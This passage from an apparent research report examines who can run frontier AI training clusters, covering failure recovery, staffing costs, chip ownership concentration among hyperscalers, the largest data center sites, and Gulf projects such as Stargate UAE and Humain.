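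Imbue's experience suggests that, with outside help, a small team can learn to run a cluster of this size in months. Imbue credits Voltage Park, a cloud provider, with helping throughout the project, along with Dell, Nvidia and the data center company H5. Dell repaired servers and supplied one of the diagnostic programs. Imbue expects about 3% of machines in a cluster of new hardware to break each week, or 4.3 per 1,000 servers per day, which is within the range Meta measured on its own clusters.

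A cluster 25 times as large would have new problems as well as more of the old ones. The dropped connections that Meta saw at start-up, for example, appeared only beyond about 64,000 GPUs. Imbue's success is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to run one job on 100,000 chips.

The neoclouds grew into that range over several years. CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and now owns chips at frontier scale. Nebius had a head start because it came out of the Russian search company Yandex and kept many of its engineers. SemiAnalysis knew of 124 GPU rental companies in October 2024 and 209 in November 2025, although some of the increase may come from better tracking. Only two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Fluidstack, are among the eight chip owners in Epoch AI's count of frontier sites. Many companies can evidently learn to run a few thousand GPUs, but far fewer can finance 100,000.

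### Electricians, technicians and engineers

Employers report a shortage of skilled staff. Hale (2026) reports in *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* that 53% of data center operators had trouble filling jobs, up from 46% a year earlier. Electrical skills were among the hardest to find, and 28% of operators had lost staff to competitors.

Uptime Institute researchers found that data center companies were increasingly confident about training junior staff but struggled to find experienced senior people, according to IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience*. A senior manager might have to find a spare transformer during a holiday week and have it installed without interrupting service. Some companies are asking senior staff to postpone retirement because training their successors takes years.

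Builders are short of workers too. In a 2026 survey of US construction firms, 58% said data centers had increased competition for workers. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* also cites figures from the recruitment company Skillit showing that data center projects pay about 32% more than other construction. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, warns that the shortage could slow construction even where companies have the money.

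A shortage of electricians helps explain delays in building frontier clusters, but not why so few companies operate them. The shortage affects established companies as well as newcomers, and a company that can afford a frontier cluster can outbid homebuilders for electricians. Established operators do have one advantage, because they already employ experienced people and need to replace only those who leave.

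The engineers who tune networks and training software are probably harder to replace, but none of these surveys counts them. Customers of Amazon's cloud told SemiAnalysis that tuning its network for training could take several engineers weeks or months. Meta's paper on communication software has 38 authors. These examples suggest a company needs dozens of specialists rather than thousands.

Pilz and Heim listed skilled personnel among the industry's "minor bottlenecks" in 2023 and expected computer hardware to be the most severe one. Their cost estimates, per megawatt of data center capacity, show how small the wage bill is:

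| Input | Estimated cost per MW |
|---|---|
| AI servers | $32 million once |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $5–15 million once |
| Electricity | $1 million a year |
| Data center staff | $55,000–275,000 a year |

Over four years, staff would account for between 0.4% and 3% of the total cost. This estimate covers technicians earning about $55,000 a year and dates from when a typical new data center had a capacity of 20 MW. Specialists cost much more, but staff would still be a small part of the total. If the operator of a 150 MW cluster hired 100 engineers at $1 million a year each, they would cost $100 million a year, less than the $124 million that Patel and Nishball estimated for the cluster's electricity.

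Experts can be scarce even when the wage bill is low, because a cheap input can still hold up a project if no one will sell it. Rental prices are a better test of scarcity, because renters would pay much more for a good operator if good operators were very scarce. SemiAnalysis found that only CoreWeave could consistently charge a premium in 2025. The Gold-rated companies generally won contracts when their price was competitive, which suggests that renters value skill but can get it from several suppliers.

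### What poor operation costs

One way to price expertise is to count the extra chips an operator without it would need. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 GPUs would spend 44% of its time on effective training with ordinary restarts and 80% with Meta's recovery method. An operator at 44% would need about 1.8 times as many chips (80 ÷ 44) to do the same work in the same time. At Patel and Nishball's price of $4 billion for 100,000 H100s in servers, the extra 82,000 chips would cost about $3.3 billion. They would also need more than 120 MW of IT power.

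The real disadvantage is larger because adding chips also adds failures. The 44% figure assumes a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart. A single run on 182,000 chips would fail about every 10 minutes, so by the same calculation it would spend all its time restarting. The operator could use the extra chips only for other jobs.

Smaller runs avoid much of the loss. If the operator instead split its 100,000 chips between two runs, each would fail every 36 minutes and reach 72% effective training time. Poor recovery therefore limits the size of a company's largest run more than it limits the company's total computing.

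Expertise is worth much less if the hardware is reliable. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, an operator that restarted everything would reach 80% effective training time instead of 93%. It would need 16% more chips to catch up, or about 24% more counting the extra failures, at a cost of roughly $0.9 billion.

Nanos, Shan and Cheang estimated how much weaker operation would cost a smaller customer that rents 5,184 GPUs for three years and uses 4,096 of them for one training job. They assumed every provider charges $4 per GPU-hour.

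| Type of provider | Work lost to failures and recovery | Total cost compared with Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-rated neocloud | 6% | 1.00 |
| Hyperscaler | 11% | 1.10 |
| Silver-rated neocloud | 21% | 1.15 |

These results come from a model, not from measurements of real clusters. Nanos and colleagues assumed that the Silver provider has more failures and takes an hour to identify each one, compared with 15 minutes for the others. They also assumed that the customer uses less advanced recovery software on Silver, which adds to the difference. Much of the hyperscaler's extra cost comes from support charges and network tuning.

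The GPU rent alone is about $545 million in this example, so a 15% difference is around $80 million. That is a good reason to choose a better provider, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded company from training a model. For serving finished models, where one failure affects only one server, the estimated difference between Gold and Silver providers is below 1% when GPU prices are equal. Anyone who only wants to serve models can therefore use a much less skilled operator.

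A rich buyer can make up for running its cluster poorly by buying more chips. A buyer that can't get more chips, because of export controls or a shortage, has to get more work out of those it has. The same is true of a company waiting for a larger grid connection. Skill matters most where money can't buy more hardware, so China's operators are an important test case.

### How the knowledge spreads

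Meta's history shows how quickly an organisation can learn to run large clusters. Meta trained OPT, which it published in 2022, on 992 A100s and recorded more than 40 interruptions in two weeks. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), the training took 57 days when it should have taken 25, which implies about 44% effective training time. By 2024, Meta was training Llama 3 on up to 16 times as many GPUs with more than 90% effective training time.

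Meta published the OPT team's log as well as its later papers, and Imbue released many of its scripts for checking servers. With these, a newcomer does not have to discover every fault itself, but it still needs people who can adapt the solutions to different machines.

Open software can spread knowledge faster because newcomers can run it without first working out how to build it. Meta's engineers maintain TorchFT, a free program that lets healthy replicas continue when another fails. But in early tests by Nanos and colleagues, comparable jobs ran more than 10% slower with TorchFT because it sent data between replicas through the servers' CPUs and a slower network. The version Salpekar and colleagues describe avoids this by letting the GPUs move the data.

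A company can also pay for recovery software. Amazon offers a system on its cloud that it has used on more than 1,000 GPUs, and Clockwork licenses a program called TorchPass. In a small test of Amazon's system, SemiAnalysis confirmed recovery in under two minutes. Nanos and colleagues still call fault-tolerant training a "secret sauce" of frontier developers and of companies willing to pay for a licence. All the tests they describe used far fewer than 100,000 GPUs.

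Even SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX ratings have spread some knowledge. In August 2025, the firm sent its list of criteria to the providers it worked with. Many seem to have delayed their tests to add missing features, and some learned from the firm that their systems had serious security holes.

Running another company's software doesn't give an operator all of that company's experience, though. FPT ran its cluster with scheduling software from Nebius, and the testers found the cluster well configured and the monitoring strong. But FPT had left its customers visible to one another on the network.

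Staff take knowledge with them when they change employers. This can include things no one has written down, such as which warnings to ignore and which to act on at once. The 28% of data center operators that lost staff to competitors also lost some expertise to them.

Automation may reduce the number of experts an operator needs. *L4* (2025) describes software that searches the logs of failed training jobs for signs of the cause, a task that otherwise takes engineers a lot of time. AI coding tools can probably help a newcomer write similar software, but the newcomer would still lack years of logs from a large cluster to test it on.

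### What is harder to copy

Large operators need proportionally fewer spare servers than small ones, because their failure rate varies less from day to day. Experienced providers told SemiAnalysis that they keep 2–6% of their servers ready to replace broken ones.

Under ByteDance's rule for spares, a cluster of 12,500 servers needed about 100, or 0.8%. With the same failure rate and repair time, a cluster of 512 servers would need 8, or 1.6%. A newcomer can afford the extra spares if it can get them, but it may have to wait for a replacement that a larger operator would have in stock.

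Failure records take time to collect, and companies rarely share them in full. SemiAnalysis had interviewed more than 150 customers of GPU clouds but still had to assume failure rates for its cost model, and it asked readers to send theirs. An operator with several years of records can recognise a bad batch of parts, or a server that keeps failing after repair, much sooner than a new operator can.

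Teams also need practice on clusters of the right size, and even Meta has to wait for enough free GPUs to test on. A newcomer can hire people who have worked at that scale, but those hires still have to learn to work together on unfamiliar equipment.

New hardware makes some of that practice out of date and gives an advantage to whoever gets it first. Meta was planning the power supply for its GB200 cluster 6 to 12 months before the chips were generally available. At a site in Malaysia in 2026, SemiAnalysis's testers, who test clusters for a living, ran out of time before they could confirm that the fast network inside a GB200 system was working properly. That network connects GPUs in a way that older servers don't.

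Much of the available expertise is also specific to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis found that providers offering both Nvidia and AMD chips in 2025 had a much worse service for AMD, often with no detailed monitoring or automatic repair. When it tested AMD chips at the Emirati company Core42, nearly all of AMD's ready-made software was built for a different network card, so the testers had to rebuild it with help from Core42's engineers. A buyer that can't get Nvidia's chips therefore goes without much of the software and experience that other operators get with them.

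## Which companies own and run the largest clusters

Google owns the most AI chips, OpenAI probably uses more computing capacity than any other AI developer, and SpaceXAI has the largest single site. The first ranking counts chips that suppliers have sold, including some not yet installed. The second counts only chips in operation, and the third covers only sites that Epoch AI has found and measured. Nearly all the figures come from Epoch AI, so they are not independent checks on one another.

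### Chips owned

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates how many chips the suppliers sold, mostly from their revenue, and then divides them among the buyers. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign because neither company is known to have delivered any to outside buyers by the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia says only that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending.

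These estimates can change a lot. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because of Amazon's disclosures, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales. The revision removed about 0.7 million H100e, more than xAI owned in total.

Another correction explains most of the difference between the 71% and Epoch AI's earlier statements. In April, Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported Epoch AI's figure as "more than 60%", and Epoch AI's newsletter put it at about two-thirds. On 15 April, Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time under "Other" owners. The error had added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total, according to the chip ownership *Changelog* (2026). With the error included, the 71% would have been about 68% (71% divided by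 1.05), which is close to two-thirds. "More than 60%" was probably a looser description of the same estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the announcement Network World was covering, now gives the share as "over 70%".

The 71% figure does not cover 2026 because Epoch AI's first-quarter data were not final when it calculated the share. The hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising, judging by Nvidia's sales. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, the five together accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data center revenue. Earlier in 2025, the four other than Meta had already accounted for about half. But Nvidia's sales exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google's TPU capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total AI computing capacity tripled.

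### How concentrated is ownership?

The table combines hyperscaler figures reported by Network World with Epoch AI's estimates for CoreWeave and xAI. The shares are based on an assumed world total of 20 million H100e.

| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
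| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5.0% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.55 million | 2.8% | 8 |
| All others | 4.35 million | 21.8% | 0–90 |

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the five largest companies, which is 71% here. Economists also square each company's percentage share and add the results, which gives more weight to large owners. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000.

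The seven named companies contribute 1,265 to the total. The others, who include all the Chinese companies, add almost nothing if there are hundreds of them. If none is larger than CoreWeave, which Epoch AI thinks is probably the sixth-largest owner, they add at most about 90. The total is between about 1,265 and 1,355, roughly the same as for a market split equally among seven or eight companies. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this measure ownership is less concentrated than the 71% suggests.

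The five firms' combined share of 71% doesn't show how unevenly ownership is divided among them. Google owns five times as much as Oracle.

Small owners barely affect the sum of squares, but they can matter a lot for policy. Suppose 100 companies each owned 0.1% of the world's computing capacity, or 20,000 H100e. Together they would own a tenth of that capacity but add only 1 point to the sum. Each would have more capacity than Meta used to train Llama 3, and a regulator would have 100 more companies to supervise.

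Both measures also depend heavily on the estimate for Google. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's chips runs from 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100e. If the other companies' figures stayed the same, the seven named companies would score about 1,180 at the bottom of that range and 1,380 at the top.

### Computing capacity used

Chip owners rent out many of their chips, so the largest users are a different group. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, which cover research, training and serving finished models.

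| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a rough estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a rough estimate of the lab's share |
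| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about its own sites |

The evidence for these figures varies in quality. OpenAI's figure has a second source, since its reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 implies about 1.64 million H100e. The main evidence for Anthropic's is an estimate by its competitor OpenAI, in a memo to OpenAI's investors. For SpaceXAI, a model run in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 635,000 H100e.

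The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are the least certain, because neither parent company publishes how it divides its chips. Google says about half of its AI computing capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Google probably had 3.4 million H100e in operation, so DeepMind's share would be about 1.6 million. Epoch AI describes parts of this estimate as guesswork, and DeepMind's true share could be from a third to two-thirds of Google's total, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing capacity.

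The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 amounted to about 16 million H100e, assuming chips take three months to install. On these estimates, the five developers used 38% of the world's capacity. The rest went to other developers and to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media. A rule covering only these five developers would have missed most AI computing but reached many of the most capable models.

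### Who depends on whom

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use. In 2025 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025. That is around half of its total, so Anthropic could not have replaced Amazon quickly.

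Some suppliers depend just as heavily on their customers. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. That customer's share fell to 45% in the first quarter of 2026, when a second customer, probably OpenAI, provided another 20%.

The hyperscalers also rent computing capacity from other companies. In 2025 Meta signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius that could cost it $7–8 billion a year once all the capacity is available. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents some of them out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. An AI developer may therefore have a contract with one company while another owns and runs the chips.

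It can also be unclear which company's total should include the capacity a cloud company uses to run a developer's model for the cloud company's own customers. Microsoft's capacity for running OpenAI's models may have been up to a quarter as large as everything OpenAI rented. Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for it and probably couldn't redirect it to research. Anthropic pays for the capacity that cloud companies use to run its models, so Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's.

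### The largest sites

The table shows Epoch AI's figures for the five largest sites at the end of November 2026, with the users it listed in June.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
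| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

Together, these five have 28% of the IT power at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's data. All five owners probably run the chips themselves.

Colossus 2 has only recently ranked first by power, and its lead is uncertain. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW. That figure then rose by 300 MW in less than four weeks, though part of the increase may be a revised estimate rather than new equipment. Colossus 2 has an estimated 1.2 times the power capacity of New Carlisle, but Epoch AI expects one in five of its power estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Colossus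 2 leads more clearly in computing capacity, with 1.45 times as much as Abilene. Epoch AI is also relatively confident about the number of chips at Colossus 2 because SpaceX, as a public company, has published specific figures.

Google owns the most chips but has no site in the top five, because it spreads them over many sites. In mid-June, it had seven sites above 100,000 H100e, more than any other company. If Google can use distant sites together for one training run, as it says it can, a ranking of single sites understates how large a run it could do.

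Eight named companies probably owned chips at sites above 100,000 H100e at the end of November, and the unnamed owners at QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and at the large Malaysian site could add one or two more. Epoch AI's June table names nine companies, but later data put Alibaba's site well below the threshold. The table projected that six more sites would pass it by the end of November. Five of them belong to companies already among the eight: three to Google, one to Meta and one to CoreWeave. The sixth, Cedar Rapids, was due to reach 990,000 H100e in mid-November but was not among the five largest sites at the end of the month, so it was probably late or smaller than planned. Prometheus was also well short of the 1 million H100e that the table projected for October.

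### Is the group widening?

The number of companies that rent out GPUs is growing, but only one neocloud, CoreWeave, is close to the hyperscalers in size. It had 17,000 GPUs and 10 MW of power at the end of 2022. Three years later it had about 497,000 GPUs and 850 MW, and it expects to reach 1,700 MW by the end of 2026. But its computing capacity grew only slightly faster than the world's in 2025, and its share of the world total stayed at around 4%.

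The other neoclouds are much smaller than CoreWeave, which cites an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 in the US and Europe combined. If that refers to computing capacity, those 15 companies had fewer than 60,000 H100e each on average across all their sites. Nebius, one of the 15, has a small fraction of CoreWeave's revenue.

Nvidia invests directly in neoclouds, partly to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating its market. Hyperscalers still pay about 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do.

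SpaceX has become a large supplier of computing capacity to its competitors. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and the AI start-up Reflection AI has agreed to pay $150 million a month for less computing capacity. Google, which already owns more chips than anyone else, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026.

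Google's price works out to about $11.50 per GPU-hour. In August 2025, three-year contracts for similar GPUs cost $3.30 to $3.96 per hour, and prices across the industry had since risen by about 30%. The deals probably differ in length and in what they include, but such a high price still suggests that even Google was short of chips it could use right away. SpaceX's rentals give developers another supplier without adding a new cluster owner.

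Anthropic could become a major chip owner. It has ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply them. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 GW of compute for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100 equivalents (H100e) per chip, that is about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. But the order appears to be tied to a data center that Fluidstack is developing, so Anthropic may own these chips without running them.

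OpenAI's plans are larger and less certain. By July 2026 it had signed contracts for 26 GW of computing capacity, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). That is almost 14 times what it was using at the end of 2025. Of the 26 GW, 10 GW is for a chip that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom and that had not yet shipped in large numbers.

Announced capacity often takes years to come online. Air Street Press counted about 2.1 million GPUs in public plans for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, but only 5% of them were in use in July. That share is probably too low, because Air Street Press still listed the first 110,000 of these GPUs at Colossus 2 as being installed, while Epoch AI estimates that they had been running since October 2025. Both sources still show far more capacity planned than running.

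Use of AI chips could become more concentrated even as ownership spreads. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. In a simple example that Epoch AI doesn't present as a forecast, two developers start with a combined 20% and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples. They would use 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. Growth that fast would require far more spending on chips, or would leave far fewer chips for everyone else.

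New owners should also pass 100,000 H100e soon. G42's site in the United Arab Emirates was due to open in December 2026 with 250,000 H100e, and the neocloud Nscale plans a site in Portugal with 470,000 by September 2027. But the largest site's capacity doubles every seven months. G42's site would have been the world's largest in early 2025, yet it would open with about a sixth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

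The largest sites under construction belong to the same companies as today's largest. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. The next four by planned size, with the owners of their chips in parentheses, are New Carlisle (Amazon), a Stargate site in New Mexico (Oracle), Hyperion in Louisiana (Meta, with outside investors) and Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI).

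## Which countries host and control large clusters

The five largest known sites are all in the United States, and American companies own the chips in each. In other countries, a foreign company often owns or runs the cluster. A government that announces a national AI project may therefore have full control of the cluster, or may do little more than host it.

A state may have any of four things:

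1. Clusters on its soil, which it can inspect and tax, and whose electricity it can cut off.
2. Ownership by its own companies, which decide who gets the chips when there are too few for everyone.
3. People able to run a cluster, who could keep it working if a foreign operator left.
4. Legal power over the operator, so that it can order the operator to turn away a customer, for example, and punish it for refusing.

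Hosting a cluster doesn't guarantee full control over it. A host government can shut down a foreign company's cluster, but it would struggle to make that company's engineers keep it running.

### National shares

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 75% of AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025. It counts systems on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the world's largest AI supercomputer at the time. The UK, Germany and Japan, which have long had large scientific supercomputers, had marginal shares.

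The sample behind these percentages covers 10–20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues think it is broadly representative, but it includes few of Google's TPUs because Google publishes little about where it uses them. Since Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, the sample may understate the American share.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a newer paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives similar estimates: in 2025 the US share was around 75% and the European Union's was less than 5%. The paper relies partly on Epoch AI, which also worked on the 2025 study, so it is not an independent check. It adds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large,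 publicly known concentration of working AI chips.

The American share by ownership was at least 78% at the end of 2025, counting only the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. It can't be compared directly with the 75%, which has a different date and sample. Neither figure shows who uses the chips, since customers can rent many of these systems from abroad.

### Where a new data center pays best

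Phillips-Robins and colleagues used a financial model to estimate the value of the same 100 MW data center in ten countries and explain why companies choose one country over another. With the chips used at Abilene, 100 MW of IT power supports about 123,000 H100e, just above the threshold for a frontier cluster.

The model adds up the site's yearly cash flows, discounted at 6% a year:

value = sum over 12 years of (cash flow in year t ÷ 1.06ᵗ) + value of the business after year 12

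In the model, a large technology company pays for the site out of its own cash. Each chip earns $10 an hour at first and less as newer chips appear, works 70% of the time, and needs replacing after four years. The result is the average of two runs, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts on gas power.

An American site is worth about $10 billion in the model. The table shows how much of that value various changes would remove.

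| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

Almost all of the cost of delay comes from the 6% discount rate. Moving every payment back a year divides the value by 1.06, a loss of 5.7%, which is close to the model's loss of about 5.5%. By the same calculation, a neocloud that pays 12% for its capital would lose nearly 11%. The model values chips at their rental price, so it leaves out what an AI developer gains by having a better AI system sooner than its competitors.

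In the model, the United Arab Emirates ranks first, followed in order by the United States, Finland, Canada, India, France, South Korea, Australia, the UK and, in last place, Germany. Saudi Arabia and Japan are not included.

The ranking largely follows how long a project takes from approval to first operation, which is an estimated 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The United States would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer, and India would rise to second if its projects took a year less.

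But speed doesn't explain much of the UAE's lead over the United States. The same site is worth 3.5% more in the UAE, while a two-month head start is worth only about 1%. Taxes, electricity or other local conditions probably account for most of the rest. Some could also come from the model's discounting by whole years, which makes its results jump when a payment moves from one year to the next.

The timelines rest partly on judgment. In Epoch AI's data, American sites took an average of 13 months with their own generators and 25 months with a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these to 18 and 30 months, because the data may overrepresent unusually fast projects and queues for grid connections have grown. Their estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India rests mainly on two projects by one company, Colt. They have moderate to high confidence in the American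 estimates and less in all the others.

The baseline also leaves out the war between the United States and Iran. With a six-month delay, more expensive construction and war insurance, the UAE's site would be worth 1.7% less than the American one. In a longer war, the UAE would fall to sixth place, 7.8% behind.

The ranking is relevant only to the first of the four things a state may have. It shows where a company like Microsoft would earn the most by building, so a country could rank first without owning any chips or employing anyone who can run a cluster.

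### Who does what in the Gulf

The table shows the roles at three Gulf projects. Several entries are inferences, because the companies often announce who is "building" a cluster without saying who will own or run the chips.

| Project | Landlord or builder | Chip owner | Operator | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 and Khazna | Unclear | American partners, probably Oracle (inferred) | OpenAI |
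| Humain Cloud, Saudi Arabia | Not published | Humain (inferred) | Humain (inferred) | Saudi government bodies and companies, some foreign firms |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | Humain and DataVolt | Nebius, for up to half of the first 100 MW (inferred) | Nebius, for its own chips (inferred) | Nebius's customers |

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 GW of data centers near Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first 1 GW, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In late October, the rest of the campus was still only planned.

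In a May 2025 announcement quoted by Epoch AI, the US government said that G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, would build the campus and that several American companies would help operate it. Oracle is the most likely of them to run the chips, since it probably does so for OpenAI at Abilene. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as the owner of the full gigawatt, but that entry describes a plan and is marked as uncertain.

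No source confirms that any of Stargate UAE was running by late October 2026. The first 200 MW was due before the end of the year. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) cites an executive at the data center company Khazna, who said that workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings within about a year of the announcement and were installing equipment inside. He expected to hand over capacity to customers in 2026. Khazna has an interest in reassuring customers, but Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* reports that the contractor ALEC had also told the Dubai stock market early in the year that the structures were up.

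Emirati officials have given a higher figure of 500 MW for the first phase, which they expected before the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The two 100 MW buildings fit the lower figure better.

Even 200 MW would make Stargate UAE a frontier cluster. With the same chips as Abilene, it would hold about 250,000 H100e if the 200 MW is IT power alone, or about 170,000 if it includes cooling and other overhead. The customer still has to install and test the servers after the handover, so the cluster may not do useful work until some time later.

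The UAE's main advantage is that state-backed companies plan the power plants, the grid and much of the demand together. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, including about 3 for data centers. Running 1 GW all year takes 8.8 terawatt-hours, and the full campus would need 44, a quarter of the country's current use. One project due in 2027 combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock. A gas plant for data centers adds another gigawatt. Together they could supply Stargate UAE but less than half of the campus.

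The cost estimates are also hard to match to the plan. The UAE's AI minister said the 5 GW campus would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $190 billion. The minister's figure may cover only the buildings and power equipment, or only the first gigawatt.

Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that, after the attacks, the UAE was revising its plan for the campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The National describes the new plan as a network of smaller sites with underground facilities, air defences and duplicate power and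 cooling.

Each of these sites would need its own grid connection and backup generators. Splitting the campus would make large training runs more expensive but would not necessarily prevent them, because data parallelism works across long distances if the fibre between sites is fast enough.

There is less evidence that Emirati staff could run the cluster alone. The Emirati company Core42 and a university in Abu Dhabi have developed the language models Jais and K2 Think, but a team can train a model on chips that someone else operates. The help that Core42's engineers gave SemiAnalysis's testers is more direct evidence of operating skill, though at a much smaller scale.

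### Humain's plans and its chips

Saudi Arabia's Humain, owned by the state's Public Investment Fund, is further from a frontier cluster. It launched in 2025, and customers now use its Nvidia and AMD systems, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. There are no reports of Humain or its suppliers disclosing how many chips are running. The American software company Adobe is also moving some of its work to Humain, where it will run on Qualcomm chips.

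In October 2026, Saudi Arabia's Humain agreed to install up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems with about 27,000 GPUs. The first 14 MW, or about 6,000 GPUs, was due to start arriving in the last quarter of the year. If these GPUs are about as fast as Abilene's, they equal roughly 15,000 H100e. The other 70 MW will use Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will get 50 MW of that capacity, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia needs American approval to import such chips.

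Humain's largest site is at Oxagon, an industrial zone on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that work had begun on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW. The infrastructure company DataVolt will own and operate the site, though "operate" probably means maintaining the buildings, power and cooling. The Dutch neocloud Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW from late 2027 and expects to bring its own Nvidia systems, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. If it does, a Dutch company will control the chips in up to half of the first 100 MW.

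A third project, a 100 MW data center in Riyadh, had only reached the tender stage in mid-October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The contract is worth an estimated $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt, a normal price for a building with power and cooling but no servers.

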